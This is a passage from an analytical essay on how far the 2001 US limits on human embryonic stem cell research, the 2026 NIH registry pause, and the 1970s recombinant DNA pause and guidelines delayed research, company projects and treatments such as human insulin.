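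### Why the two main studies differ

The time window accounts for part of the difference. Vakili and colleagues added up twelve years of papers in a field that grew very fast, so the early years hardly affect their total. If Americans wrote 14 of the first 42 papers, and this was 60 percent below what they would otherwise have written, 21 papers would be missing. Adding them back would raise the American share for the whole period from 34 percent to less than 35, so a severe early shortfall is consistent with an unchanged twelve-year share.

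Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country among its authors, while Furman and colleagues used one author's address. Under the first method, a project that an American moved to a partner's laboratory in Israel still counted in full for the United States. The difference seems to matter little, because Furman and colleagues' estimates barely changed when they counted any paper with an American author as American.

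The choice of comparison field matters much more. Furman and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other fields, one consisting of 559 papers that appeared next to the core hESC papers in the same journals and the other of 93 core papers on adult and animal stem cells. The table gives the American shortfall they found with each.

| Comparison field | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
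| RNAi | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Other stem cell research | 28% (not significant) | 36% | None (5% above, not significant) |

Measured against other stem cell research, the shortfall was smaller and had disappeared by 2004. This agrees with what Vakili and colleagues found using the same comparison.

Furman and colleagues chose RNAi as the comparison field because scientists cannot easily switch between RNAi and hESC research. A stem cell biologist who lost access to human embryonic cells could turn to mouse cells. Such switching would make the estimated hESC shortfall larger when measured against other stem cell research, but the shortfall is smaller by that measure than against RNAi. Two explanations remain. The controversy may have discouraged all American stem cell research, in which case the comparison with other stem cell research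 understates the damage. Or Americans may have been losing ground in stem cells generally, for reasons unrelated to Bush's policy, in which case the RNAi comparison overstates the policy's effect. The published data are not enough to tell which is right.

RNAi is an imperfect comparison for hESC research. Löser and colleagues, some of whom had worked with hESC, pointed out in 2012 that any laboratory with ordinary molecular biology skills can use RNAi, whereas hESC are scarce, hard to keep alive and need specially trained staff. The number of papers citing the core RNAi work rose from under 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004. Americans had also written about three-quarters of the core papers on RNAi but only a third of those on hESC. Furman and colleagues answer that the American share of later citations was similar in both fields before 2001. Still, expertise in growing hESC was concentrated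 from the beginning in a few laboratories in the United States, Israel, Australia, Britain and Singapore, so Americans may never have been likely to dominate the field as they did RNAi.

Research on induced pluripotent stem cells might be a better comparison. These are adult cells that scientists have reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones, so the work needs similar skills but no embryos, and the funding limits did not cover it. Löser and colleagues found that the American share of papers on these cells fell from 67 percent in 2008 to 49 percent in 2011 as the technique spread, which shows how quickly an early lead can shrink without any restriction. But the American share of hESC papers in 2011 was lower still, at 41 percent, so the limits could have had a modest lasting effect.

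The comparison by Vakili and colleagues also has a weakness, because ten countries in their data, including Germany, Japan and Italy, restricted hESC research more tightly than the United States did. Those countries wrote 28 percent of other stem cell papers but only 11 percent of hESC papers. With less competition from them, an unrestricted United States should have written a larger share of hESC papers than of other stem cell papers, as the 34 countries with flexible rules did (54 percent compared with 43 percent).

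Comparing the United States only with the flexible countries gives a rough correction. On the published shares, American hESC output over the whole period was then about 7 percent lower than expected when measured against other stem cell research, and about 30 percent lower when measured against RNAi, which is not far from the Furman estimate. The smaller figure seems more plausible for the decade as a whole, because other stem cell research has more in common with hESC research than RNAi does. But the limits may also have discouraged other stem cell research, so the larger figure remains possible.

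### New cell lines

The policy targeted derivation, the making of new cell lines, and overall totals could hide damage to that work. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 hESC papers by subject and found 94 on derivation. The American share of these was 25 percent in 1998 to 2001, 14 percent in 2002 to 2005, and 27 percent in 2006 to 2008. Over the same periods, the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other types of cell rose from 25 to 32 to 33 percent.

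The pattern is what one would expect if the limits worked as written, and the fall after 2001 is statistically significant. However, the pattern is based on very few papers. Americans took part in two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. Four of the five papers from the second period had foreign co-authors. Moon and Cho also identified derivation papers loosely, through search terms such as "in vitro fertilization" and "clone cells".

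Vakili and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the effect was small, describing a 6.12 percent reduction in American derivation research. The figure is a difference of 6.12 percentage points between the American share of all hESC papers (30 percent) and of derivation papers (24 percent) over the whole period, or about a fifth in relative terms. Their claim that derivation made up less than a tenth of the field's papers is better supported.

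Up to 2008, the cut-off date probably changed scientists' choice of cells less than critics of the policy feared. They had argued that the approved lines were few and poor. Löser and colleagues found in 2010 that 75 percent of American hESC papers had used at least one line from the original Wisconsin laboratory or its offshoots. The figure was also about 75 percent in Britain, where scientists could use newer lines, and 90 percent in Canada. Scientists apparently preferred lines that others had already described well. The cut-off date may have mattered more later, or for projects that needed particular lines, such as the 116 known lines carrying genetic changes linked to inherited diseases.

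In Moon and Cho's data, the American share of all hESC papers rose from 22 percent in 1998–2001 to 30 percent in 2002–2005, while the American share of RNAi papers fell from 47 to 39 percent. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would attribute to Bush's policy an increase of about 15 points in the American share. That estimate is unreliable because the baseline period contains only 14 American papers, but its direction makes some sense, since the policy also opened federal funding for the field. Furman and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction using citations, which were plentiful before there was much hESC research to count.

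### Where the work went

Some of the restricted research moved to American states that paid for it themselves. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that began funding in 2005 or 2006 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey), those that began in 2007 or 2008 (Maryland and New York), and the rest. Output followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007. It then climbed steeply in the first group, slipped in the second before recovering once state funding began, and fell in the states without programmes. California produced 30 percent of American hESC papers and Massachusetts 12 percent.

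The states with programmes already had strong universities, so the money was not the only difference between them and other states. The timing suggests, though, that the money had an effect. Alberta, Cheng and colleagues (2015) studied four programmes separately in *Assessing State Stem Cell Programs in the United States*. According to a summary of their results by SSTI, an American organisation that follows state science policy, researchers in California and Connecticut outperformed those elsewhere, while the programmes in New York and Maryland only helped their states keep pace.

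The amount of state money that reached hESC research is less clear. Vakili and colleagues cite a figure of $250 million for 2007. Furman and colleagues, relying on press reports, say that by then the states had awarded only a limited fraction of the approved money as research grants. Some of the grants went to other stem cell work. According to *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010), a Georgia Tech press release, Connecticut devoted 97 percent of its grants to hESC research and California 75 percent, but New Jersey and New York only 21 percent each. Levine said in the same release that nobody yet knew whether scientists drawn in by the programmes were committed to the field or were relabelling their work to qualify.

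State money came too late to start the American recovery. New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005, after the citation estimates had turned upwards in 2004. Private donors and foreign partners probably contributed, as Furman and colleagues argue, but the federal programme may have contributed more. Papers from the first federal grants, approved in 2002, would have begun to appear a year or two later. Federal spending on hESC research reached about $24 million in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. In a 2010 count by Löser and colleagues, about 70 percent of the American papers that used the two most popular Wisconsin lines acknowledged money from the NIH or another government body. If federal grants did help start the recovery, part of the "rebound" was permitted research getting under way, which did not require scientists to get round the limits.

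Research also moved abroad, or at least grew faster there. Levine found that Singapore's share of hESC-related papers was 8.8 times its share of highly cited biology papers, and Israel's was 6.5 times. Vakili and colleagues report that almost 30 percent of American hESC papers had foreign co-authors. They also report that Americans worked with partners in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other stem cell research and RNAi. Löser and colleagues (2010) put the share of American papers with foreign partners at 22 percent, and Moon and Cho put it at 41 percent, so the figure depends heavily on which papers a study includes.

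It is harder to show that the American policy caused the growth abroad. Vakili and colleagues quote interviews in China, India and Brazil in which scientists and others described American reluctance as an opening for their countries. Moon and Cho found that from 2002 to 2005, seven permissive countries' share of derivation papers was about 18 percentage points higher than their share of all hESC papers. But Israeli scientists had already helped to make the first Wisconsin lines, and Levine notes that the countries that did best had long-standing supportive policies of their own. Furman and colleagues found few countries that changed their rules sharply because of Bush's decision. They estimate that foreign hESC work was about 7 percent above the RNAi pattern in 2002 and 2003 and 28 percent above it from 2004 to 2007, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be zero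 or negative.

If some of the foreign growth was displaced American work, the Furman method overstates the American loss. For example, Americans and foreigners might each have written 100 papers without the limits. If the limits stopped 20 American papers and foreign laboratories produced 10 of them instead, the counts would be 80 and 110. The ratio of American to foreign papers would fall by 27 percent, but American output would fall by only 20 percent and world output by 5 percent.

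Displacement also matters for the harm that supporters of the policy wanted to avoid. Löser and colleagues found that laboratories in 24 countries had reported at least 1,071 hESC lines by November 2009, up from 414 at the end of 2005. As Bush had promised, federal money did not pay for making them. For people who objected to destroying embryos regardless of who paid, the policy prevented at most part of the harm, and these studies don't estimate how much.

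### From missing papers to lost time

The citation estimates give a rough length of time to use in the cost-of-delay formula. The yearly American shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.8 years of expected American work if RNAi is the comparison, and about 0.8 years if other stem cell research is. Americans wrote between a third and two-fifths of the world's hESC papers in most counts, so the world lost between three and fourteen months of follow-on research over those seven years. The true figure is lower if foreign laboratories did some of the missing work.

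This sum gives every year and every paper equal weight, although the field was growing and a few papers matter far more than the rest. American papers remained unusually influential. Those from 2007 to 2010 averaged 12.6 citations a year, compared with 9.5 for hESC papers worldwide, according to a 2012 count by Löser and colleagues. That makes it less likely that the limits prevented the most important American work, but they could still have stopped a single project that would have led to a treatment years sooner.

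## Company projects, careers and treatments after the stem cell limits

Companies do much of the work of turning stem cell research into treatments. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, studied whether the 2001 American limits affected companies developing cell therapies, which are treatments made of living cells. They used a commercial database to identify 521 projects that companies had moved into trials between 1986 and 2011, and compared American companies with foreign ones, which the limits did not directly affect. The *Journal of Management Studies* published a later version in 2019.

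Huang and Jong expected the limits to affect companies through universities. A company developing a cell therapy needs ideas from academic laboratories, experts to ask when something goes wrong, and investors who believe the field has a future. According to a survey they cite, 31 percent of new drugs and medical products drew on recent academic research.

### Fewer American projects, or a smaller share

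In 2002 American companies started 26 cell therapy projects and foreign companies started five. By 2005 American companies had fallen behind, with 10 projects to foreign companies' 24, but they led again in 2006. Huang and Jong credit the recovery to state programmes, above all the $3 billion that Californian voters approved in November 2004. But lawsuits delayed that money, and California did not award its first $12.1 million until April 2006. If the California programme helped companies recover by 2006, it probably did so by raising expectations.

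The fall looks less dramatic in the totals for longer periods, which cover the 483 projects that began from 1997 onwards.

| Start of project | US projects | Foreign projects | US share | US failure rate | Foreign failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 41 | 19 | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| 2001–2003 | 52 | 27 | 66% | 92% | 85% |
| 2004–2008 | 106 | 107 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 2009–2011 | 52 | 79 | 40% | 27% | 24% |

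American companies started about 10 projects a year before 2001, 17 a year from 2001 to 2003, and 21 a year from 2004 to 2008, so 2005 was a bad year in a growing industry. The American share shrank, but it kept shrinking after Obama lifted the limits in 2009, which suggests that foreign companies were catching up for other reasons too. The 2014 figures show no quick rise in American starts after 2009, with an average of 17 a year from 2009 to 2011, although Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, an account of the published study, describes one.

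Huang and Jong found a similar dip in American universities' share of cell therapy deals, which fell from 15.8 percent in 1998–2000 to 10.3 percent in 2001–2003. The number of deals involving American universities stayed about the same, at about 10 in the earlier period and 11 in the later one. Their share fell because companies made more deals with other partners, which raised the total from 63 to 107.

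The evidence on failures is somewhat stronger. Huang and Jong counted a project as failed if the company stopped developing it and found nobody to license it. Of the 52 American projects from 2001 to 2003, 48 failed. At the foreign failure rate, 44 would have failed, so the raw difference comes to about four projects. After adjusting for the type of company and project, they estimated a failure rate of 94 percent for American projects and 82 percent for foreign ones. (The low rates for 2009 to 2011 mostly reflect projects that had not yet had time to fail.)

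That estimate depends on the adjustments. The extra American failures were significant at the usual 5 percent level only when the model included details of each project, such as how long it lasted. Adjusting for duration is questionable, because failing early makes a project short. Huang and Jong found no significant difference when they looked only at American projects and compared all those begun after 2001 with earlier ones.

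It is also unclear why limits on hESC research should have hurt cell therapy in general. Even in 2012, after the limits had ended, hESC research received only $146 million of the $1.4 billion that the NIH spent on stem cells. More than a third of the American projects used the patient's own cells, which cannot come from an embryo. Huang and Jong think the policy made investors and partners wary of the whole field. Other factors, such as the fall in biotechnology share prices after 2000, may have hurt American companies in the same years. The study provides evidence of a temporary American disadvantage in the early 2000s, but it gives little basis for saying how much of that disadvantage the limits caused.

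### What scientists planned and what they did

Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in mid-2001. He had decided to go before Bush announced his stem cell policy, though he cited political uncertainty as a main reason. His departure still became the standard example of the brain drain that critics expected from the policy.

In *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, Levine (2006) tried to find out how typical Pedersen was. He surveyed 1,033 American stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and received 365 usable responses. Among those who ran laboratories, 34 percent thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years to study stem cells elsewhere. A few months later, he surveyed laboratory heads in less controversial fields, and only 21 percent expected to leave their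 institution.

The gap could reflect opportunity as much as distress. *Hard Data* (2006), a post on the blog California Stem Cell Report, reprints another of Levine's findings, that stem cell scientists were significantly more likely than the others to have received a job offer in the previous twelve months. California had just promised $3 billion, and other states were starting their own programmes. A scientist who left Michigan for California was a loss to Michigan but still part of American research.

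Levine did find that state policy affected scientists' plans to move. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their likelihood of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after he adjusted for age, tenure and other differences. The federal limits applied in every state, so a survey of Americans could not isolate their effect. When Levine asked what would matter most in a decision to move, 37 percent of laboratory heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15 percent chose state funding.

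The survey also missed the people the limits may have affected most. Levine included only scientists who had worked on a stem cell project in the previous six months, so the survey cannot measure how many students chose another field or how many scientists gave up stem cell work because of the limits.

Scientists' stated plans can be checked against the addresses on their papers from 1998 to 2008. hESC researchers moved abroad more often in 2003, but the increase was small enough to be chance and soon reversed. Among those who moved to another city, the share going to California rose from 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then fell to about 7 percent, the usual figure for life scientists. These records do not show the feared exodus, but they include too few hESC researchers to rule out a modest one.

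In August 2010 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, blocked the federal funding rules that had replaced Bush's. The order stopped new hESC funding and raised fears of a complete ban until an appeals court suspended the order while considering the government's appeal, according to *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. Levine then surveyed stem cell scientists again. Of the 370 researchers, 50 were delaying planned hESC work, 34 were shifting away from it and 44 said the uncertainty was impeding their research, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (Levine, 2011) reports that the effects also reached scientists who did not work with hESC.

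These answers are more trustworthy than the 2005 predictions because people were describing decisions they were already making. Reports of duplicate laboratories built after 2001 are also more trustworthy, since bills and equipment can confirm that a second laboratory existed. But stem cell scientists wanted more federal money and knew that politicians would read the survey results, so they had a reason to exaggerate. About one in seven reported a delay, so even if none exaggerated, most had not put off any hESC work.

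### Did the limits help to produce an alternative?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into cells resembling embryonic ones by adding four genes. In 2007 Yamanaka's group and James Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which had first isolated hESC, did the same with human cells. These were the first induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSC), which are made without embryos. They can be made from a patient's own cells, which may avoid immune rejection.

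Some opponents of hESC research think that ethical limits encouraged this discovery. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, made this argument to the NIH in April 2026. Its *Public Comment* (2026) quotes Yamanaka's recollection of seeing an embryo and thinking of his daughters: "we can't keep destroying embryos for our research". The institute concludes that limits can lead scientists to new methods that everybody can accept.

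Yamanaka's account is good evidence that moral discomfort can motivate a scientist, but weak evidence that the American limits led to reprogramming, because he worked in Japan, which restricted hESC research more tightly than the United States did. Thomson is more relevant because he worked in the United States, but his original lines were among those that federal money could support, so he could have continued with hESC research. He had also spoken publicly of his unease about it. Neither man's history shows that he took up reprogramming because of the funding rule, which is the kind of evidence needed to credit the Bush policy.

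Researchers who use hESC argue the opposite, that iPSC depend on embryonic stem cell research. Yamanaka tested genes known to matter in embryonic stem cells, and his group needed hESC to judge whether the reprogrammed human cells resembled embryonic ones. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) argues that hESC are still the benchmark for checking iPSC.

The limits seem to have done little to delay or speed up the discovery of iPSCs, even though it depended on embryonic stem cell research. The first reprogramming experiments used mouse cells, and much of the underlying knowledge came from mouse embryonic stem cells, which the limits never covered. The human work needed a few good hESC lines for comparison, and those were available.

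The limits may have had more influence on how quickly American laboratories adopted iPSC. They did not cover iPSC, so in 2008 scientists who were tired of keeping separate accounts had an extra reason to switch. But scientists kept moving to iPSC after Obama removed that reason. The NIH (2026) reports that its spending on iPSC is still rising, while spending on hESC has been roughly level since 2019. Most laboratories would probably have switched anyway, because iPSC are more convenient and raise fewer ethical concerns.

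### Where the treatments stand

More than 27 years after scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, the most advanced treatments based on them are in or near Phase III, the large trials that regulators normally require before approving a drug. In April 2026 the ISSCR listed the targets as Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a drug-resistant form of epilepsy. Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reports that the Parkinson's and diabetes trials are under way in the United States and the epilepsy trial is about to begin. The Charlotte Lozier Institute points out that all FDA-approved stem cell therapies use adult stem cells.

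According to the ISSCR, nearly half of the world's trials of hESC-derived products were taking place in the United States in late 2024, so the 2001 limits evidently did not drive the field out of the country permanently.

The trial record sets an upper bound on the harm the limits can have done to patients so far. No treatment has been approved, so nobody has lost years of access to one. The loss would be the time between the date a treatment would have arrived without the limits and the date it does arrive. If the limits had halted all hESC research worldwide for their full seven years and seven months, with no catch-up, patients would lose about 20 percent of the treatments' value under the cost-of-delay formula at a 3 percent discount rate.

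The actual delay was almost certainly much shorter. If it matched the three to fourteen months of world research that the citation studies imply, the loss is between 1 and 3 percent. For a treatment that stopped the progress of Parkinson's disease, a 3 percent loss would still be large. The loss would be close to zero if the trials failed, or if iPSC treatments worked equally well and arrived at about the same time.

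The limits could have done more harm than these figures show. They might have permanently ended a project that would have led to a discovery, and trial records would not show that loss. They might also have delayed clinical work more than laboratory work, because the stem cell lines eligible for federal money might have been good enough for a paper but not for a treatment. Levine noted in 2006 that all 21 lines then eligible had been grown on a layer of mouse cells, which complicates their use in patients, and that a study of nine of them had found serious abnormalities as they aged. However, companies could always make better lines with their own money.

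Treatments are also only part of the value of the research. Scientists use hESC to study early human development and test drugs, and the trial record does not set an upper limit on those benefits.

### Did the limits save embryos?

Bush did not want taxpayers to encourage further destruction of embryos, so he limited federal money to stem cell lines for which, in his words, "the life or death decision has already been made". The policy achieved this as far as federal funding went. The Dickey Amendment already barred federal funding for making new lines, and Bush's policy removed the prospect of federal grants for using them.

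The stem cell limits probably had little effect on the number of embryos destroyed, because laboratories abroad or with other funding kept making new lines. Americans published few papers on new lines in the first years of the policy, so their laboratories may have used fewer embryos. But most of those embryos were surplus from fertility treatment, and clinics would probably have discarded many of them. Nobody seems to have counted what happened to the embryos that American scientists did not use.

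For some supporters that count was never the main point. The Charlotte Lozier Institute quotes the scholars Benjamin Hurlbut and Jason Scott Robert, who argue that a chilling effect is not in itself an objection to a funding limit. Rules that protect human research subjects are also meant to discourage some research. On this view lost papers are a consequence of a moral rule, and counting them doesn't settle whether the rule was right. The argument is sound on that point, but somebody who accepts it still needs to know how much research was lost and whether the rule prevented the wrong or only kept public money out of it.

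### The NIH pause of 2026

On 23 January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing applications to add new hESC lines to its registry, the list of lines that scientists can use with federal money. A day earlier it had announced that it would end support for research using fetal tissue from elective abortions. The registry pause leaves 503 approved lines available, more than 200 of which carry mutations associated with disease. The NIH asked for public comments by 24 April on whether iPSC and other methods could replace hESC.

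The NIH mainly argues that demand has fallen. Scientists have submitted fewer new lines, and the agency last approved one in December 2023. Health officials add that the alternatives are now good enough. Jim O'Neil, the deputy health secretary, said in an NIH announcement that Americans "deserve better alternatives to human embryonic stem cells". The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had told senators in 2025 that the products of science should be ethically acceptable to everybody.

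The Charlotte Lozier Institute extends Bhattacharya's point to public health. Some Americans hesitated to take COVID-19 vaccines because of their links to cell lines from aborted fetuses, and the institute expects people to refuse hESC treatments for similar reasons. That may happen, but the comparison is imperfect because authorities offered the vaccines to healthy people, while a patient with severe epilepsy that drugs don't control has more to lose by refusing treatment.

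Some supporters want more than a pause. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* reports that a letter with 23 cosigners asked the NIH to "permanently end" applications for new stem cell lines.

The ISSCR asked the NIH to lift the pause. It argued that iPSCs cannot fully replace hESCs, that future lines may fill gaps in the existing ones, and that unstable policy could disrupt treatments just as they reach late trials. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents over 100,000 researchers, also asked for an end to the pause (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). The Council on Governmental Relations, which represents more than 230 research institutions, wanted the NIH to support new lines as well as existing ones.

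The need for a benchmark is a good reason to keep the 503 approved lines, but a much weaker reason to add more. The lack of recent applications suggests that the pause hinders little research, but also that it protects few embryos. The ISSCR overstates this second point when it says that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed". Federal money cannot pay for making a line, but private laboratories have some reason to make one if it could be used in federally funded research.

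The experience of 2001 suggests that the immediate harm to research will be small. Scientists then mostly used a few well-described lines, even in countries where newer ones were available, and today's list is far longer than the 21 lines available under the 2001 limits. As in 2001, the harm would grow if scientists later needed a line that the cut-off excluded. The effect on confidence is harder to predict. The companies in Huang and Jong's study were supposedly reacting to what the limits implied about the field's future, and in 2010 some scientists delayed work or left the field because they did not know which rules would apply. The number of hESC projects that American companies start or abandon over the next few years would be a better measure of this effect than new registrations, which had almost stopped before January 2026.

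## Histories and participants' accounts of the recombinant DNA pause

Nobody seems to have measured the effects of the recombinant DNA pause as researchers did for the stem cell limits, and doing so would be hard. The standard method was barely a year old when the halt began in July 1974, so there is no earlier trend to project forward. Scientists abroad observed the halt too, which leaves no unrestricted country to compare with the United States. The available sources are memoirs, interviews, archives and, for one laboratory, evidence from a patent trial. They are good on dates but much weaker on what would have happened without the pause, and most of the people who have offered an opinion on that helped to run it.

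### Seven months of halt, then almost four years of rules

Historians can identify some of the work that the voluntary halt stopped. David Baltimore, one of the signatories of the 1974 letter, set aside his polio studies, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the episode. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent colleagues around the world a 16-page memorandum promising to stop plasmid experiments already under way. Fredrickson reports that the version of the letter in *Nature* was missing a word, and that Ephraim Anderson, who directed a British public health laboratory, mistook it for a ban on research he had been doing for years.

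The halt delayed the two classes of experiment named in the letter by at most seven months. Other work could continue, but Distillations reports that laboratories around the world stopped work "officially or unofficially", which suggests that some people also held back from work the letter didn't cover.

The rules that followed restricted research for longer than the pause itself. In "shotgun" experiments, researchers put pieces of an animal's entire DNA into bacteria. One working group at Asilomar placed these experiments in its highest hazard class and treated mammalian DNA as especially suspect. Few laboratories had the containment that such work now needed, and many participants went home to ask their universities for new facilities. The first substantial loosening took effect on 2 January 1979, 53 months after the halt began, and another followed in January 1980.

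The rules also slowed the research that could have shown whether they were necessary, even though the stated purpose of the pause was to allow time to evaluate the hazard. In the preface to his 2001 memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

Part of the loss was a few people's time. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his working hours as NIH director on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the halt, was one of the people best placed to do the research, but he had little time left for it because he was travelling the country to speak to city councils and university boards. He told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Counts of papers or grants would not measure this lost time.

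### The estimate of two or three years

The only overall estimate of the delay comes from LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist who served three terms on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), the NIH committee that drafted and revised the guidelines. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters wrote that Asilomar and the RAC were unlikely to have set the research back by more than two or three years. He gave no calculation.

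As a rough check, if the field lost 24 to 36 of the 53 months before the rules first loosened, it moved at between a third and just over half of its normal speed. That may be about right for work with mammalian or viral DNA, which needed the scarcest laboratories, but it looks too slow for the field as a whole. In a letter drafted in February 1978, Berg put the number of studies using recombinant DNA at more than 250, and by January 1980 the NIH was funding over 1,000 projects. Walters meant his figure as an upper limit, and it seems reasonable as one.

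Under the cost-of-delay formula at a 3 percent discount rate, a delay of two to three years would reduce the value of everything that arrived late by 6 to 9 percent, and a six-month delay would reduce it by 1.5 percent. The difference matters a great deal because what recombinant DNA has produced is so valuable, but the historical accounts are not enough to determine which figure is right.

Walters thought part of the delay was avoidable. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, was worried that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly and that the RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Her complaint carries weight because she had been one of the earliest advocates of caution. Walters traced the problem to the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. He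 added that an activist health secretary and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new regulator may have added to the delay. The Asilomar organisers had asked for continuous review, so some of the delay came from a failure to carry out their plan.

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was much harsher. He had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the halt, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build nuclear fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Watson changed his mind before anyone had new evidence about the danger, and at Asilomar he complained that scientists could not even measure the risks. His view was therefore a guess about the hazard, though people sometimes say events proved him right. It also doesn't help estimate how long the delay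 was.

Berg, by contrast, came to view the pause more favorably. When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he had any regrets, he said the halt had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again. In old age he was proud of it. His view probably changed partly because of how things turned out, since by then the restrictions were gone and he had a Nobel Prize for the research.

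### Human insulin

Human insulin, the first commercial medicine made with recombinant DNA, is the best documented test of what the rules delayed. Three groups raced to produce it: one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), one under Walter Gilbert at Harvard, and Genentech, which the UCSF biochemist Herbert Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in April 1976.

The UCSF group began with the rat insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that made cloning much easier. The RAC provisionally approved it in mid-January 1977, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, and Ullrich started before that happened. Cook-Deegan accepts that this was a misunderstanding. Ullrich had heard about the approval by telephone, and a colleague made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

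On 4 February the laboratory learned that the plasmid was not yet certified, but the work continued into early March. By then Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the cloning with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April, and the university announced the result on 23 May.

By that account, the rule delayed the group by less than twelve weeks. It did not make the work safer, because tests that spring found pBR322 to be among the safest plasmids available, and the NIH certified it in July. William Rutter, who headed the laboratory, also testified that his scientists had held back earlier work while they waited for a better plasmid, but it is unclear how long they waited.

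The rule may have barely delayed the experiment. In 1995, in a patent suit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly, a federal judge found that the DNA sequences UCSF had published came from the original pBR322 clones. Gilbert, whose group had been UCSF's rival, made the comparison as an expert, though Ullrich agreed that one of the sequences was very unlikely to have been reproduced by chance. If the judge was right, the rule mainly delayed publication. In 1997 an appeals court reversed his ruling that the university's conduct had made the patent unenforceable.

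Gilbert faced stricter conditions when he moved from rat to human insulin. In *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, an interview for the educational website DNAi, he describes flying a group of students and postdoctoral researchers to England with "a laboratory in a kit". They worked at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, which had one of the few maximum-containment laboratories. Everybody changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out. After a month they had failed to make human insulin.

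Experiments fail in ordinary laboratories too, so the rules may not have caused the failure. But they made it hard to try again the following week, and most experiments succeed only after repeated attempts. The website's caption blames "a moratorium" in the late 1970s, although the halt had ended in February 1975 and Gilbert was dealing with the containment rules. Later accounts often treat the halt and the rules as one, which makes the halt look longer and more damaging than it was.

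*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Genentech's Boyer decided to have chemists build the insulin gene from scratch. He had seen breaches of the rules derail projects and did not want to work in a maximum-containment laboratory. In February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. Riggs later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

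Some of the guidelines' ordinary rules probably applied to Genentech's early work, at least at the university, though accounts of the race tend to assume otherwise. Genentech was spending private money, which the guidelines did not cover, but part of the work took place in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, which depended on NIH grants, and putting a synthetic gene into bacteria still meant making recombinant DNA. The chemists' method mattered more than the source of the money, because the strictest containment rules addressed the danger that a fragment of natural animal DNA might carry an unknown harmful gene. A gene that chemists had assembled piece by piece carried nothing unknown, so Genentech's main advantage was that it didn't need a high-containment laboratory like Porton Down.

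| Date | Step towards human insulin |
|---|---|
| March 1977 | UCSF confirms that it has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| December 1977 | Genentech and City of Hope announce that bacteria have made a human hormone, somatostatin, from a synthetic gene |
| September 1978 | The same team announces human insulin from bacteria |
| Late 1978 | Eli Lilly signs a contract with Genentech; the NIH begins to relax its guidelines |
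| October 1982 | The FDA approves the product |

Without the rules, researchers might have isolated the human insulin gene soon after the rat gene. If bacteria would otherwise have made human insulin immediately after March 1977, the rules delayed it by 18 months. The actual delay was almost certainly shorter, because isolating a gene is easier than getting bacteria to make a useful protein from it. The rules could even have sped up the work. Yi argues that Genentech might not have won the race without Asilomar, and the synthetic route that the rules encouraged worked first.

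Most of the four years from September 1978 to approval went to manufacturing, clinical trials and regulatory review, which any producer would have needed. The RAC reviewed plans for large-scale production that Genentech and Lilly submitted voluntarily, but Fredrickson believed this helped prevent delays. People with diabetes also already had a substitute in insulin from pigs and cattle. At a 3 percent discount rate, even an 18-month delay would have reduced the value of the improvement over animal insulin by about 4 percent.

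The insulin case probably understates how much the rules hindered other projects. Chemists in 1977 could build only short genes, which was enough for insulin because it is a small protein. Insulin also attracted investors and some of the world's best laboratories, which had strong reasons to find a way around the rules. A scientist who needed a long human gene and had no company backing might have waited until 1979.

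### Breaches and how they came to light

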